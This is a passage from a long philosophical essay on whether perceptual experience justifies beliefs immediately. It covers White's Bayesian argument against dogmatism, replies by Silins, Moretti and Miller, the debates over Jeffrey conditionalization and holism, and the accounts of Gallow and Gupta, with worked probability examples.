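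Wright suggests that Alston's distinction might help here. He thinks the examples most clearly show that a person cannot use such an argument to *claim* justification, whether to herself or to others. It is a further question whether she can *have* justification because of it. A dogmatist might therefore be right that people can learn about the world by perception without first having grounds to trust it, while his opponent might be right that nobody can cite what she has learned this way as grounds for trusting perception.

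### Trust without evidence

Wright thinks people have this justification without having to earn it, and he calls it "entitlement". Klemick's *Perceptual Justification and the Demands of Effective Agency* reports that, in Wright's 2004 account, an entitlement is a warrant for trusting that something is so, or taking it for granted, for reasons that have no bearing on whether it is likely to be true. One of his arguments is that people are entitled to accept a claim if they have no evidence against it and it must be true for rational decision-making to be possible. The claim that perception is generally reliable plausibly meets both conditions. Wright adds that nobody can opt out of making decisions.

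Klemick objects that our being unable to help relying on perception is only a fact about human psychology, and doesn't show that we are right to rely on it. He therefore starts from the claim that control over one's circumstances is good and reasonable to aim at. Developing an argument of Sellars's, he reasons that we can have such control only if our perceptual beliefs are generally true, and concludes that it is reasonable to accept that they are. Accepting a claim, in his sense, means using it as a premise in reasoning and action, which is less than believing it. He admits that his argument does not show that the sceptic is wrong about perception.

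If entitlement counts as justification, Wright's view may not be an alternative to foundationalism. A person's trust in her senses would be justified without resting on justification for anything else. Strong theory-dependence would then be false as a claim about every justification, though it could still be true of beliefs based on experience. If entitlement is something less than justification, justified beliefs about tables and trees rest on an assumption that is not justified. Wright can reply that trusting is different from believing, and that we should not expect the same standards to apply to both.

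Entitlement also helps Roxanne less than it helps people who rely on their eyes. Rational decision-making does not depend on one fuel gauge, and she could check it with a borrowed dipstick. The same goes for a quiz contestant's feeling of confidence, which she can check by looking up the answers and seeing how often she was right. Since Wright's reasons for trust have no bearing on how likely a source is to be right, she can't use them to decide whether a strong feeling of confidence warrants a credence of 0.8 or 0.95.

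## The probabilistic argument against immediate justification

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that the shopper can't rule out a white table under red lights just by looking at the table, because its looking red should make her more worried about that possibility, not less. He concludes that the table's look justifies her in believing that it is red only if she has independent justification for thinking that it isn't a white table under red lights. Independent justification is justification she would have had without looking at this table.

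Suppose that before she looks, her credence that the table is red is 0.3 and her credence that it is white under red lights is 0.1. The remaining 0.6 covers everything else, such as a blue table or a white one in ordinary light. The table will look red only in the first two cases.

| Possibility | Credence before looking | Does it look red? | Credence after it looks red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.3 | yes | 0.75 |
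| White under red lights | 0.1 | yes | 0.25 |
| Anything else | 0.6 | no | 0 |

When the table looks red, she can discard the last row. The other two credences add up to 0.4, and dividing each by 0.4 makes them add up to 1 again. Her credence that the table is red rises from 0.3 to 0.75. But her credence that it is *not* white under red lights falls from 0.9 (0.3 + 0.6) to 0.75.

Her confidence that the table isn't a white table under red lights falls because most of her original 0.9 came from possibilities such as the table being blue, which the look of the table excluded. This is surprising because she has also become more confident that the table is red, and a red table can't be a white table under red lights. So evidence can support one claim and count against another that follows from it.

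### The general argument

The fall does not depend on these particular numbers. Let R be "the table is red", E "the table looks red", and S any hypothesis that is incompatible with R but guarantees E. P(S|E) is the probability of S given E.

1. Since S guarantees E, P(E|S) = 1. Bayes's theorem says that P(S|E) = P(S) × P(E|S) / P(E), so here P(S|E) = P(S) / P(E).
2. P(E) is at most 1, so P(S|E) is at least as high as P(S). It is higher if S had some probability and E was not already certain.
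3. So P(not-S|E) is no higher than P(not-S).
4. R entails not-S, so P(R|E) is no higher than P(not-S|E).
5. So P(R|E) is no higher than P(not-S).

The last step concerns the probabilities the shopper assigns before she looks. To get from these to her credences afterwards, we need conditionalization, the rule that when she learns E, her new credence in a proposition should equal her old credence in it given E. It follows that her new credence that the table is red can't exceed her old credence that it was not white under red lights. In the example, these credences are 0.75 and 0.9.

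White also gives an example in which the result seems right without any algebra. In Moretti's retelling in *In defence of dogmatism*, a man goes to sleep knowing that someone will draw one of three cards at random and follow its instructions. One card says to replace his hands with perfect fakes, one to leave them alone, and one to remove them and leave stumps. His credence that he won't have fake hands is 2/3. When he wakes, he sees what look like hands, which rules out the third card, so his credence that he doesn't have fake hands should fall to 1/2.

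Silins, in *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*, points out that White's argument moves from credence to justification twice and needs a stronger assumption the second time. To show that the shopper can't gain justification for not-S by looking, White need only assume that evidence can't improve her justification for a claim if it ought to make her less confident of it, which is hard to deny. To show that she needs independent justification for not-S, he must also assume that being justified in believing R goes with a high rational credence in R. If justified belief requires a credence of 0.95, for example, she must have started with a credence of at least 0.95 in not-S. Given her initial credence of 0.3 in R, she would have needed about 0.984.

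### What the limit does and doesn't require

The argument applies only to hypotheses that predict the experience. Silins notes that the hypothesis that nothing material exists does not predict that anyone will seem to see hands, and neither does the bare hypothesis that one is a deceived brain in a vat, since such a brain might have any kind of experience. The hypothesis that one's eyes are unreliable does not predict a particular experience either, so White's argument does not show that looking at a table can't count as evidence against it.

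The argument also does not apply to some immediate justification. If a woman's evidence that she has a headache is the headache itself, no hypothesis on which she has no headache can predict that evidence. Some philosophers similarly hold that a person's perceptual evidence is that she *sees* her hands, which a handless brain in a vat could not do. But White's argument is aimed at dogmatists like Pryor, who usually hold that the deceived person has the same evidence as everyone else.

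Even where the argument applies, the shopper can have a high credence in not-S without trusting the shop's lighting. Suppose she distrusts it so much that she thinks half of the tables that look red there are white, but she expects only one table in fifty to look red. Her credence that a given table is white under red lights is then 0.01, so her credence in not-S is 0.99. If the table does look red, however, her credence that it is red should be only 0.5. Her credence in not-S was high because she didn't expect the table to look red.

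So how confident she should be depends on P(R|E), her earlier credence that the table is red *given* that it looks red, and not on the limit in White's argument. A defender of strong theory-dependence will say that this conditional credence amounts to a background theory about how far to trust such looks. A foundationalist can reply that it doesn't need the support of a theory. Perhaps anyone with no information about the lighting ought to be fairly confident that a thing is red, given that it looks red. But the foundationalist then has to accept that this attitude was appropriate before she looked, so this experience can't be what justifies it.

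### Comesaña's argument

Juan Comesaña has a more general argument, which does not mention sceptical hypotheses or even perception. He restates it in *Falsehood and Entailment*, published in 2015. Suppose Mary knows that no person has ever lived to 130 and that Abel is a person. These facts are her evidence, E, and they seem to justify her in believing p, that Abel won't live to 130. But E doesn't entail p, since Abel could be the first. Now consider the proposition "not-E or p", which is false only if her evidence is true and Abel does live to 130. The argument runs:

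1. If E justifies Mary in believing p, she is also justified in believing "not-E or p".
2. This justification does not come from p, unless it comes from E.
3. It does not come from E.
4. So she is justified in believing "not-E or p" independently of both E and p.

One could defend the first premise with the principle that people are justified in believing whatever they know to follow from something they are justified in believing, since "not-E or p" obviously follows from p. But some philosophers reject that principle, and Comesaña thinks he can do without it. Mary can't reasonably be more confident that Abel will die before 130 than that either her evidence is false or he will die before then, because any doubt about the second claim should carry over to the first.

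Comesaña adds that a well-known objection to the general principle relies on his narrower principle. Suppose a mathematician correctly deduces a theorem by a long proof, and her colleagues then mistakenly tell her that the proof contains a subtle flaw. She still knows the axioms and has deduced the theorem from them, but she is no longer justified in believing it, because she is now unsure whether the axioms could be true and the theorem false.

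The second premise assumes that E is Mary's only evidence. So p can justify a further claim for her only because E supports that claim. Otherwise, a conclusion could justify something that its evidence does not.

The third premise is the least obvious. "Not-E or p" follows from not-E, so if Mary learned that her evidence, E, was false, she would be justified in believing the disjunction. Comesaña argues that E can't also justify it. If it could, Mary would know in advance that she would end up justified in believing "not-E or p" whether she learned E or not-E. But then she would already be justified in believing it before she learned either.

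The shopper's numbers support him. If E is "it looks red" and p is "it is red", "not-E or p" is false only if the table is white under red lights, so its probability starts at 0.9. There is a 0.4 probability that the table will look red, which would lower this to 0.75, and a 0.6 probability that it won't, which would raise it to 1. Her starting credence has to be the average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.9), so they can't both be higher than it. Learning E therefore can't be what makes "not-E or p" probable, though it can still be probable afterwards.

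If the argument works, it works in every case where evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it, including ordinary predictions like Mary's, so it gives no special reason to distrust perception. Its conclusion also resembles the connection requirement on inference, which a foundationalist like Fumerton can accept.

### Basic justification without evidence

Comesaña seems to reach a similar conclusion in the 2015 paper. If E was all of Mary's evidence, and neither E nor p justifies "not-E or p", then she is justified in believing "not-E or p" without evidence. Comesaña argues that such propositions become part of a person's evidence, since it would be arbitrary to say that they support some things but not others. Mary's evidence then includes both E and "not-E or p", which together entail p. He concludes that a person's evidence always entails what it justifies. It follows that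 evidence can be false, because Mary would be just as justified if Abel did live to 130.

Comesaña also thinks that perceptual beliefs can have what he calls "basic" justification, which comes neither from other beliefs nor from evidence of any kind. Suppose Beatrice looks at a penguin called Pingu, and Claire has exactly the same experience while hallucinating. Comesaña thinks that both are justified in believing that Pingu is a penguin, and that nothing serves as their evidence for it. On his view, their experiences give them that proposition as a reason for believing other things, such as that Pingu is an animal, but are not reasons for believing the proposition itself.

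He rejects the view that the experience itself is evidence, because the proposition that Beatrice is having a certain experience is about Beatrice, not Pingu, just as the fact that a newspaper published an editorial about gun control is not a fact about gun control. He also rejects the view that Beatrice has her reason because she *knows* that Pingu is a penguin, since Claire doesn't know this and seems equally justified.

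This seems to conflict with the title of Comesaña's 2013 chapter, *There Is No Immediate Justification*, because basic justification would count as immediate by Pryor's definition. The two positions are consistent if Comesaña is denying only that a piece of evidence can by itself justify a belief it doesn't entail. Beatrice's belief is not a counterexample to that claim, because it isn't based on evidence. If this reading is right, he and Pryor disagree more about how experience justifies perceptual beliefs than about whether those beliefs need support from other beliefs.

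Basic justification also keeps the second premise of his argument from applying to Beatrice. "Pingu is a penguin" does not get its power to justify from any evidence, so nothing stops it from justifying "either I am not having this experience or Pingu is a penguin", which follows from it. But then Beatrice can apparently rule out being deceived by this experience just by having it, as the shopper seemed to do. Comesaña's account avoids his own argument but needs another answer to the problem of easy knowledge.

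### Necessary conditions and grounds

Silins accepts White's calculation and still thinks that experience can justify beliefs immediately. Suppose a person's experience justifies her in believing that she has hands only if she has independent justification for believing that she isn't a handless brain in a vat having that experience. It doesn't follow that the second justification is part of the first. If her experience justifies her in believing that she has hands, she also has justification for believing that all hands are hands, since she must have the concept of a hand. But nobody thinks that her belief that she has hands rests on this trivial truth.

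He also offers an explanation of why the two justifications would go together. Suppose people are justified by default in rejecting a sceptical hypothesis unless they have reason to suspect it is true. Everyone agrees that experience justifies a person's belief only if she has no such reason. Her lack of such a reason would then explain both why she is justified in rejecting the hypothesis and why her experience can justify her belief.

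In this reply, Silins concedes that the shopper should become less confident of not-S when the table looks red, and that she can't become justified in believing not-S by reasoning from the table's colour. This gives him a simple answer to the problem of easy knowledge, but he gives up Pryor's (2000) suggestion that a person could have perceptual justification even if she had no independent grounds to appeal to. He also needs an account of what justifies us in rejecting sceptical hypotheses, and he is willing to borrow one from opponents such as Cohen or Wright.

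Moretti doubts that the comparison with "all hands are hands" is fair. White's result is about degrees of confidence, and a person's confidence that she has hands does not vary with her confidence in a triviality. The shopper's confidence that the table is red does vary with her opinion about the lighting. If her credence that the table was white under red lights had been 0.3 instead of 0.1, and her credence that it was red had still been 0.3, the look of the table would have raised her credence in red only to 0.5. Moretti thinks many philosophers will say the most natural explanation is that her justification for R rests partly on her justification for not-S. Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, makes a related point about a man looking at his hand. If he had reason to think that he was a handless brain in a vat, the same experience would support a claim about the computer controlling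 the brain.

But these examples show only weak theory-dependence, which foundationalists can accept. A probability of 0.3 for trick lighting may reduce the support by being a reason for suspicion, even if a low probability would not have supplied any of the support. The probabilities are the same on either account, and they show which credences fit together without showing which are based on others. White's argument therefore needs a further premise about explanation to establish strong theory-dependence.

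Silins has an independent reason to prefer his own account. If perceptual justification rested partly on grounds for rejecting sceptical hypotheses, perceptual beliefs would be doxastically justified only if people based them on those grounds, and it is hard to believe that they do. His opponents can say that people often rely on assumptions they never think about, as the driver does when she sees that the gauge reads "E". But the driver could name her assumption if asked, whereas few people could say what entitles them to dismiss the hypothesis that they are brains in vats.

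### Changing the probability theory

Another response is to admit that dogmatism conflicts with standard Bayesianism and to blame Bayesianism. In standard probability theory, the probabilities of S and not-S add to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other. This is a strange way to represent someone who has never thought about trick lighting and has no evidence about it either way. We might want to say she has little confidence that the lighting is normal *and* little confidence that it isn't.

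According to Moretti, Pryor proposed a theory in which the credences in a set of alternatives can add up to less than the credence that one of them is true. An experience could then increase confidence in not-S without having to lower confidence in S. *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty* (Jehle and Weatherson 2012) suggests basing probability on intuitionistic logic, in which "S or not-S" is not automatically true. Peter Kung keeps the standard probabilities but argues that evidence can support a claim without making it more probable.

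In an earlier proposal, from 2007, Brian Weatherson represents an uninformed person by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Using a range isn't enough by itself. Suppose the shopper's credence in red is 0.3, but her credence in white under red lights could be anything from 0 to 0.7. If we conditionalize on E with each of these numbers, her credence in not-S never rises, and her credence in red ends up between 0.3 and 1. This is presumably why Weatherson also changes the rule for updating.

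All these philosophers concede that White's argument is sound if the usual rules of probability and conditionalization apply here. But they can't reject those rules in every case. Suppose the shopper knows that the shop contains 30 red tables, 10 white ones under red lights and 60 others. If she is looking at one chosen at random and it looks red, her credence that it is red should plainly be 0.75. As Moretti reads them, Pryor and Kung intend their revisions for people who have no information about the sceptical hypothesis. Dogmatism may be safe for such people, but it is much less clear what number, if any, should represent their confidence that the table is red.

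### Updating on the colour of the table

In *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, Brian Miller argues that we can keep standard probabilities, because White's argument depends on a tacit and mistaken assumption about which proposition the shopper updates on. Miller observes that conditionalization tells people how to adjust the rest of their credences once one has changed, but not which credence an experience should change first. White has the shopper become certain that the table *looks* red and work out her other credences from that. But a dogmatist thinks her experience immediately justifies her in believing that the table *is* red, so the dogmatist should let the experience raise her credence in that proposition directly. Miller notes that Pryor made a comparable suggestion in 2013.

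Suppose the look of the table makes it reasonable for her to raise her credence that it is red from 0.3 to 0.95, and she is certain that it looks red. The remaining 0.05 must go to a white table under red lights, so her credence in not-S rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Her new credence in red is also higher than her old credence in not-S. White anticipated this reply and objected that she would still have to take into account that the table looks red. Miller answers that this limits her credence in red only if she updates on nothing else.

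He doesn't want her to become certain that the table is red, because then no later evidence about the lamps could make her doubt it. He therefore recommends Jeffrey conditionalization, a more general rule that lets an experience raise a credence to some value below 1.

Miller's reply shows that dogmatism and Bayesianism are consistent, but it doesn't show that 0.95 was a reasonable credence. In the shop with 100 tables, only 30 of the 40 that look red are red, so a shopper who became 95% confident each time would be overconfident. Miller can say that her knowledge of the shop limits what the experience justifies. He accepts that earlier attitudes can have this effect, but he places it outside the model, before the probabilities come in, and doesn't explain it. The philosopher David Christensen had already complained that this leaves too much for Bayesians to explain. White's calculation at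 least gives the shopper a definite answer, which is correct in the cases we can check.

### Noticing how things look

Moretti also objects that White's formulas describe someone who comes to *believe* that the table looks red, but he doesn't try to put the experience into the model. According to Moretti, the belief and the experience can have opposite effects. Trick lighting would make the table look red, so believing that it looks red should make her more suspicious. But the experience represents the table as being red, which is incompatible with trick lighting. If she has the experience without reflecting on it, he thinks she can become more confident that the lighting is normal.

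Moretti admits that when she does reflect, the belief overrules the experience, if she can work out what the belief supports. In his example, a man with his eyes shut faces a randomly chosen wall of a room with two red walls and two white ones, and one of the white walls is under a red light. When the man opens his eyes and the wall looks red, Moretti says that he is at first justified in believing that it is red. But if the man then considers that it *looks* red, he should reason that three walls would look red and only two of them are red, so his credence that the wall is red should be 2/3. His credence that it isn't a white wall under a red light should fall from 3/4 to 2/3.

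In another of Moretti's examples, a nearly infallible oracle tells someone in advance that the wall will look red. When it does, she gains no further reason to think that it is red, although she now has an experience that she didn't have before. McCain and Moretti later went further and argued that an appearance loses its power to justify as soon as the person becomes reflectively aware of having it. (They direct this at the view that appearances justify because of how they feel.)

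So Moretti's defence protects dogmatism mainly for small children, perhaps for animals, and for adults who aren't reflecting on their experience or have no way to estimate how likely an illusion is. Oddly, it also implies that the man in the room can lose his justification for believing that the wall is red just by paying attention to how it looks. Moretti could answer that people often lose justification when they notice a relevant fact. But the man knew about the red light all along, and if he had fully believed each red-looking wall to be red, he would have been wrong one time in three.

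A quiz contestant who says she is 80% sure of her answer is like the man who has noticed how the wall looks, because she could hardly report her confidence without being aware of it. If she also knows how often she is right when she feels that sure, then by Moretti's own account she should base her confidence on that record, and the feeling adds nothing to it.

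## How background beliefs change what an experience supports

In White's example, the shopper's credence that the table was red depended on how likely she thought trick lighting was before she looked. Confirmational holists think that evidence from experience generally works like this. The best-known, the American philosopher W. V. Quine, agreed with the French physicist Pierre Duhem that a hypothesis usually predicts nothing by itself. "This bean is red" implies that the bean will look red only if we add that the light is normal and that the viewer's eyes are working. If the bean looks green, at least one of these claims is false, but we can't tell which from the look alone. According to Morrison's *Evidential Holism*, Quine once held that "the whole of science" is involved in every prediction, and later settled for "more modest chunks" of it.

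Boge, writing in *Synthese* in 2025, describes confirmational holism as the view that we can test a hypothesis only by embedding it in a network of others, so evidence can confirm only the network. Morrison distinguishes this view, which sounds bad for foundationalism, from the more radical claim that it makes no sense to talk about the support for a single belief. Even if an experiment bears on a theory as a whole, scientists may be able to use probability theory to work out how much support each part receives, and Quine agreed that they could. The inference many holists draw from prediction to confirmation is also doubtful, because it assumes that whatever makes a prediction is what gains support when the prediction comes true, and most theories of confirmation reject that assumption.

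These doubts do not undermine weak theory-dependence, which is a more modest claim. Holists sometimes seem to claim more. Gallow at one point imagines a belief that experience supports only because a background theory "vouched for it", which sounds like strong theory-dependence. But his definition of holism requires only that undercutting defeat be possible, and Pryor accepts that too.

### Jeffrey's rule and what it leaves unchanged

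Holists tend to deny that all confirmation rests on certainties about experience. Jeffrey conditionalization seems well suited to their view because it doesn't require such certainties. But Christensen (1992) argued that Bayesian theories based on this rule can't account for something any adequate holism should explain. Weisberg (2009) supported a similar objection with a proof.

The rule applies to a partition, which is a list of propositions exactly one of which is true. Suppose an experience changes a person's credences in the members of the partition, E₁ to Eₙ. Her new credence in any other proposition A should then be

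P_new(A) = P_old(A | E₁) × P_new(E₁) + … + P_old(A | Eₙ) × P_new(Eₙ).

Suppose 70% of the red beans in a bag are cherry-flavoured and 10% of the others are. If a glimpse of a bean makes someone 90% confident that it is red, her credence that it is cherry-flavoured should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. If the glimpse makes her certain that it is red, the same calculation gives 0.7, which matches ordinary conditionalization.

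The rule also keeps A independent of the partition if A was independent of it before the update.

1. Put "A and E₁" in place of A in the formula. E₁ is incompatible with the other members of the partition, so every term except the first is zero, and P_new(A and E₁) = P_old(A | E₁) × P_new(E₁).
2. Divide both sides by P_new(E₁). This gives P_new(A | E₁) = P_old(A | E₁), and the same holds for the other members. This property is called rigidity.
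3. Now suppose that A was independent of the partition, so that P_old(A | Eᵢ) = P_old(A) for every member Eᵢ. The formula becomes P_old(A) multiplied by the sum of the new credences in the members. They add up to 1, so P_new(A) = P_old(A).
4. By steps 2 and 3, P_new(A | Eᵢ) = P_old(A | Eᵢ) = P_old(A) = P_new(A). So A is still independent of the partition.

### The red bean

Suppose a woman draws a bean from a bag in which one bean in five is red. There is also a 0.1 chance that the light in the room is red, independent of which bean she draws. The bean looks red to her, and her credence that it is red rises from 0.2 to 0.9. If she applies Jeffrey's rule to the partition "red" and "not red", her credence that the light is red stays at 0.1, and the two propositions remain independent. The rule therefore implies that if someone then tells her the light is red, she should still be 90% confident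 that the bean is red. This is wrong, because the news about the light is an undercutting defeater and her credence should go back to 0.2.

She can avoid this by updating her beliefs about the bean and the light together. Each may be red or not, so there are four possibilities. Suppose a bean looks red with probability 0.95 if either it or the light is red, and 0.05 otherwise.

| Bean | Light | Credence before looking | Chance of looking red | Credence after it looks red |
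|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.063 |
| red | normal | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.566 |
| not red | red | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.252 |
| not red | normal | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.119 |

Each figure in the last column is the earlier credence multiplied by the chance beside it, divided by the sum of these products, 0.302. Her credence that the bean is red rises to 0.63, the sum of the first two rows. Her credence that the light is red also rises, from 0.1 to 0.31, because red light would make the bean look red whatever its colour. If she then learns that the light is red, only the first and third rows remain, and her credence that the bean is red becomes 0.063/(0.063 + 0.252), or 0.20.

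This update also follows Jeffrey's rule, applied to a partition with four members. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, therefore replied that Weisberg had used an unsuitable partition. Before the woman looks, red light is irrelevant to the colour of the bean, but afterwards it should count against the bean's being red. Her experience has changed some of the conditional credences that the rule holds fixed, so she cannot apply the rule to a partition of just "red" and "not red". Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, points out that Jeffrey regarded rigidity, the requirement that these conditional credences stay fixed, as a condition for applying the rule.

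Jeffrey had another reason for recommending partitions made of combinations. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* gives the example of a dirty red hat. Seeing it should affect a person's credences that the hat is red and that it is dirty. Since a hat can be both, the partition has to list four combinations: red and dirty, red but not dirty, dirty but not red, and neither. Listing combinations also allows an experience to create a connection between the colour of a bean and the light.

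Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, argues that Weisberg's story is inconsistent in another way. Sophia sees a sock and becomes more confident that it is red. If "red" and "not red" make up the whole partition, the only relevant effect on her is this increase in confidence. She has learned nothing about its cause, which for all she believes could be clairvoyance or a lapse of reason, so she has no reason to lower her confidence when she hears about the lighting. She should lower it only if she connects the increase with her eyesight, and in that case the partition was too coarse. Huber concludes that the problem may limit where Jeffrey's rule applies but doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

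These replies seem correct, but on the finer partition, the experience itself has to produce the connection between the bean and the light before the rule is applied. The rule can therefore accommodate undercutting defeat, but it does not explain it.

### Holism and the order of experiences

Weisberg's second argument gave his paper, *Commutativity or Holism?*, its title. The order of two experiences often shouldn't matter. But suppose one look makes a person 90% confident that a bean is red and another makes her 60% confident. If each look sets her credence, she ends at 60% when the looks come in that order and at 90% when they are reversed.

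Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that an experience supplies a factor by which a person should multiply her odds. A credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4 and a credence of 0.9 to odds of 9 to 1, so a look that takes her from one to the other multiplies her odds by 36. Since multiplying by two numbers gives the same result in either order, so do two updates with fixed factors. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* explains that Carl Wagner later proved something close to the converse. Under weak conditions, updating on one partition and then on another gives the same credences in either order only if each update has the same factors whether it comes first or second.

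Weisberg concluded that we have to choose between guaranteeing that the order of experiences doesn't matter and letting background beliefs change what an experience supports. Giving each experience a fixed factor gives us that guarantee, but holists think the factor should vary with background beliefs. When the bean looks red, for example, the odds that it is red should rise by a factor of 19 if the woman is sure that the light is normal, by a factor of about 6.8 if she thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the light is red, and not at all if she knows the light is red.

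In 1980, Daniel Garber noticed a further problem with Field's proposal. Suppose a glimpse of a tablecloth in dim light raises someone's credence that it is green from 0.2 to 0.4, which multiplies the odds by 8/3. If every identical glimpse multiplied the odds by the same factor, five of them would make her 97% confident, although the last four gave her almost no new information.

Marc Lange replied in 2000 that the examples confuse the order of experiences with the order of numbers. A look that makes a person 90% confident when it comes first need not do so when it comes second, because by then she has different beliefs. So reversing the two numbers does not describe the same two looks in reverse order. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* adds that the same experience might call for different partitions at different times. For example, someone who knows the colour of a tablecloth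 but not the lighting may learn only about the lighting when she looks at the cloth.

The bean example allows both holism and order-independence. The chances for the four combinations of bean and light are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, whatever the woman believes about the light. If she looks at the bean before learning that the light is red, her credence that the bean is red rises from 0.2 to 0.63, then returns to 0.2 when she learns about the light. If she learns about the light first, her credence stays at 0.2. The factor for "the bean is red" on its own still varies with her opinion of the light. So Weisberg's dilemma arises from the coarse partition, at least where we can assign chances like these.

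### Gallow's rule

Gallow agrees with Weisberg that the older rules fail, and proposes a new one. In his example, Sabeen is about to see a cube that she thinks is equally likely to be red or green. She is 90% confident that the light is normal, and otherwise it is a trick light that can make the cube look either colour, whatever its real colour. When the cube looks red, she might update on the proposition "if the light is normal, the cube is red". This rules out only a green cube in normal light, which had a credence of 0.45. Dividing the remaining credences by 0.55 raises her credence in trick lighting from 0.1 to about 0.18. But she had no more reason to expect a trick light to make the cube look red than green, so seeing it look red should not raise that credence.

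If the cube had looked green, her credence in trick lighting would have gone up by the same amount. A bookmaker who knew this could sell her a bet that pays $110 if the light is normal. She would consider $99 a fair price to buy the bet beforehand and $90 a fair price to sell it back afterwards, so she would lose $9 whatever colour she saw.

Gallow thinks that her experience has a different content. It does not give her the evidence that if the light is normal, the cube is red. Instead, if the light is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if the light is a trick, she has no evidence about its colour. She should therefore update separately within each theory about the light and leave her credences in the theories alone. Where each tᵢ is a background theory and eᵢ is her evidence if that theory is true, the rule is

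P_new(A) = P_old(A | t₁ and e₁) × P_old(t₁) + … + P_old(A | tₙ and eₙ) × P_old(tₙ).

For Sabeen, this gives 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, so she should be 95% confident that the cube is red. If she then learns that the light is a trick, her credence goes back to 0.5.

Sabeen could reach the same result by conditionalizing on "the cube looks red". Gallow replies that this proposition can also be undercut. Sabeen might learn that someone has given her a drug that makes her a bad judge of how things look to her. If she conditionalizes instead on "the cube seems to look red", Gallow can imagine another drug that would undercut that proposition too. Foundationalists who think that some beliefs about a person's own experience can't be undercut will deny that this always works. Gallow does not try to persuade them, and claims only to show how to update if they are wrong.

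The rule goes wrong when an experience should change a person's confidence in a background theory. Suppose, for simplicity, that beans look red exactly when they or the light are red. Under the rule, the woman with the bag of beans would be 92% confident that a red-looking bean was red, and her credence in red light would stay at 0.1. But beans would look red in 28% of draws and be red in 20% of draws, so her confidence should be 20/28, or about 71%, and her credence in red light should rise to about 0.36.

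Gallow anticipates this problem. Under his more general rule, theories that disagree about what the evidence is gain or lose credence according to how well they predicted the evidence they agree on. A person who thinks the light is normal and a person who thinks it is red can agree that the bean looks red. With that as the shared evidence, the rule gives the woman the correct figures of 0.71 and 0.36. Gallow also has people keep their original credences and apply the rule to all their evidence at once, so that the order of their experiences doesn't matter.

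Huber argues that both of Gallow's rules are special cases of Jeffrey's rule. Sabeen's update, for example, is what Jeffrey's rule gives if her experience sets "normal light and red cube" to 0.9, "normal light and green cube" to 0 and "trick light" to 0.1. So Gallow has not shown that we need to abandon Jeffrey's rule. But he does offer a method for choosing the partition and some of the numbers, which Jeffrey's rule does not.

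Gallow partly has in mind Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows. If Sabeen knows that the cube is red, that is her evidence, and whether she knows it may depend on whether the light *is* normal but need not depend on whether she has reason to think so. A foundationalist could accept this. But the 0.9 in the calculation is Sabeen's own credence that the light is normal, and her credence that the cube is red varies with it.

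### Where the inputs come from

We still need to know what makes one partition, or one set of new credences, the right response to an experience. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* begins with a person who looks at tea leaves and becomes confident that the stock market will soon collapse, which Jeffrey's rule permits.

The partition must be fine enough to include combinations of propositions about the colour of the cloth, the lighting, whether the person's eyes are working, whether she is dreaming and anything else that might later undercut what she has learned. A complete partition may therefore be as hard to find as a proposition that captures exactly what an experience has taught her. This weakens one of the main reasons for preferring Jeffrey's rule to ordinary conditionalization, which was that people can hardly ever find such a proposition.

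An experience has to fix a person's new credences in combinations of propositions, as well as in each proposition separately. In one of Miller's examples, someone sees a ball and becomes 70% confident that it is red and 90% confident that it is spherical. Her confidence that it is both could still be anything from 60% to 70%.

How an experience should change a person's credences can depend on earlier experiences that those credences don't record. If a second glimpse of the tablecloth is just like the first, it should hardly change her credence that the cloth is green. This can't be worked out from her credence of 0.4, because she could have reached 0.4 in some quite different way. She may remember that the cloth looked "somewhat more green than blue", but that description is too vague to show that the new glimpse adds nothing. An exact description of the earlier experience among her beliefs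 would solve the problem, but Jeffrey wanted a theory that did not require such descriptions.

The bean calculation avoided the difficulty because we were given the chances that a bean would look red in each kind of light, which made the calculation equivalent to ordinary conditionalization on "the bean looks red". The formal rules don't supply these chances. Foundationalists and their opponents will disagree about whether the chances amount to a background theory, as they did about the shopper's conditional credences.

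### Gupta's hypothetical given

The philosopher Anil Gupta starts his account of experience from the view that perceptual judgments depend on background beliefs. In *Empiricism and Experience* (2006), he argues that an experience gives a person only a conditional entitlement, rather than propositions. If she is entitled to her view of herself and the world, the experience entitles her to certain judgments. For example, the look of a bean leads someone who takes the light to be normal to judge that the bean is red, while the same look leads someone who takes the light to be red to no judgment about its colour.

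On this view, an experience can be the same in an illusion as in accurate perception without being false, since it presents no proposition. But people want to know what they may in fact judge, not only what they may judge if their views are in order. Much of their view of the world comes from earlier perceptual judgments, so their views and their perceptual judgments seem to depend on each other in a circle.

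Gupta accepts that a person's view and her judgments depend on each other in a circle. Berker (2011) explains in *Gupta's Gambit* that this approach was inspired by Gupta's work with Nuel Belnap on the revision theory of truth, in which a circular definition can still settle some questions. We start with a guess about what the defined word applies to, use the definition to revise the guess, and repeat. If every starting guess leads to the same answer, the answer does not depend on the guess. Similarly, a person's view and her experiences lead her to judgments, which may force her to revise her view, and she then judges her next experiences using the revised view. If all reasonable starting views would converge in this way, Gupta thinks that she is unconditionally entitled to the view they converge on and to her judgments.

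The beans can illustrate how such convergence could happen, although Gupta's account is not about probabilities. Suppose Ann is initially 10% confident that the light is red and Ben is 90% confident. They see a bean that looks red. Ann should now be 63% confident that it is red, and Ben 22%. The next three beans don't look red. Each has a 5% chance of not looking red in red light, compared with 77% in normal light, so Ben's confidence that the light is red falls to about 1% and Ann's to almost zero. Ann is now 83% confident that the first bean was red, and Ben is 82% confident. Their disagreement has nearly disappeared, much as the first ancestor's influence faded in the chain of bacteria.

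Ann and Ben converge because they agree about how often beans look red in each kind of light and neither began with complete certainty. Someone certain that the light was red would still give the first bean a 0.2 chance of being red. So would someone who believed that a computer was producing the looks independently of the beans. Gupta therefore counts some starting views as inadmissible.

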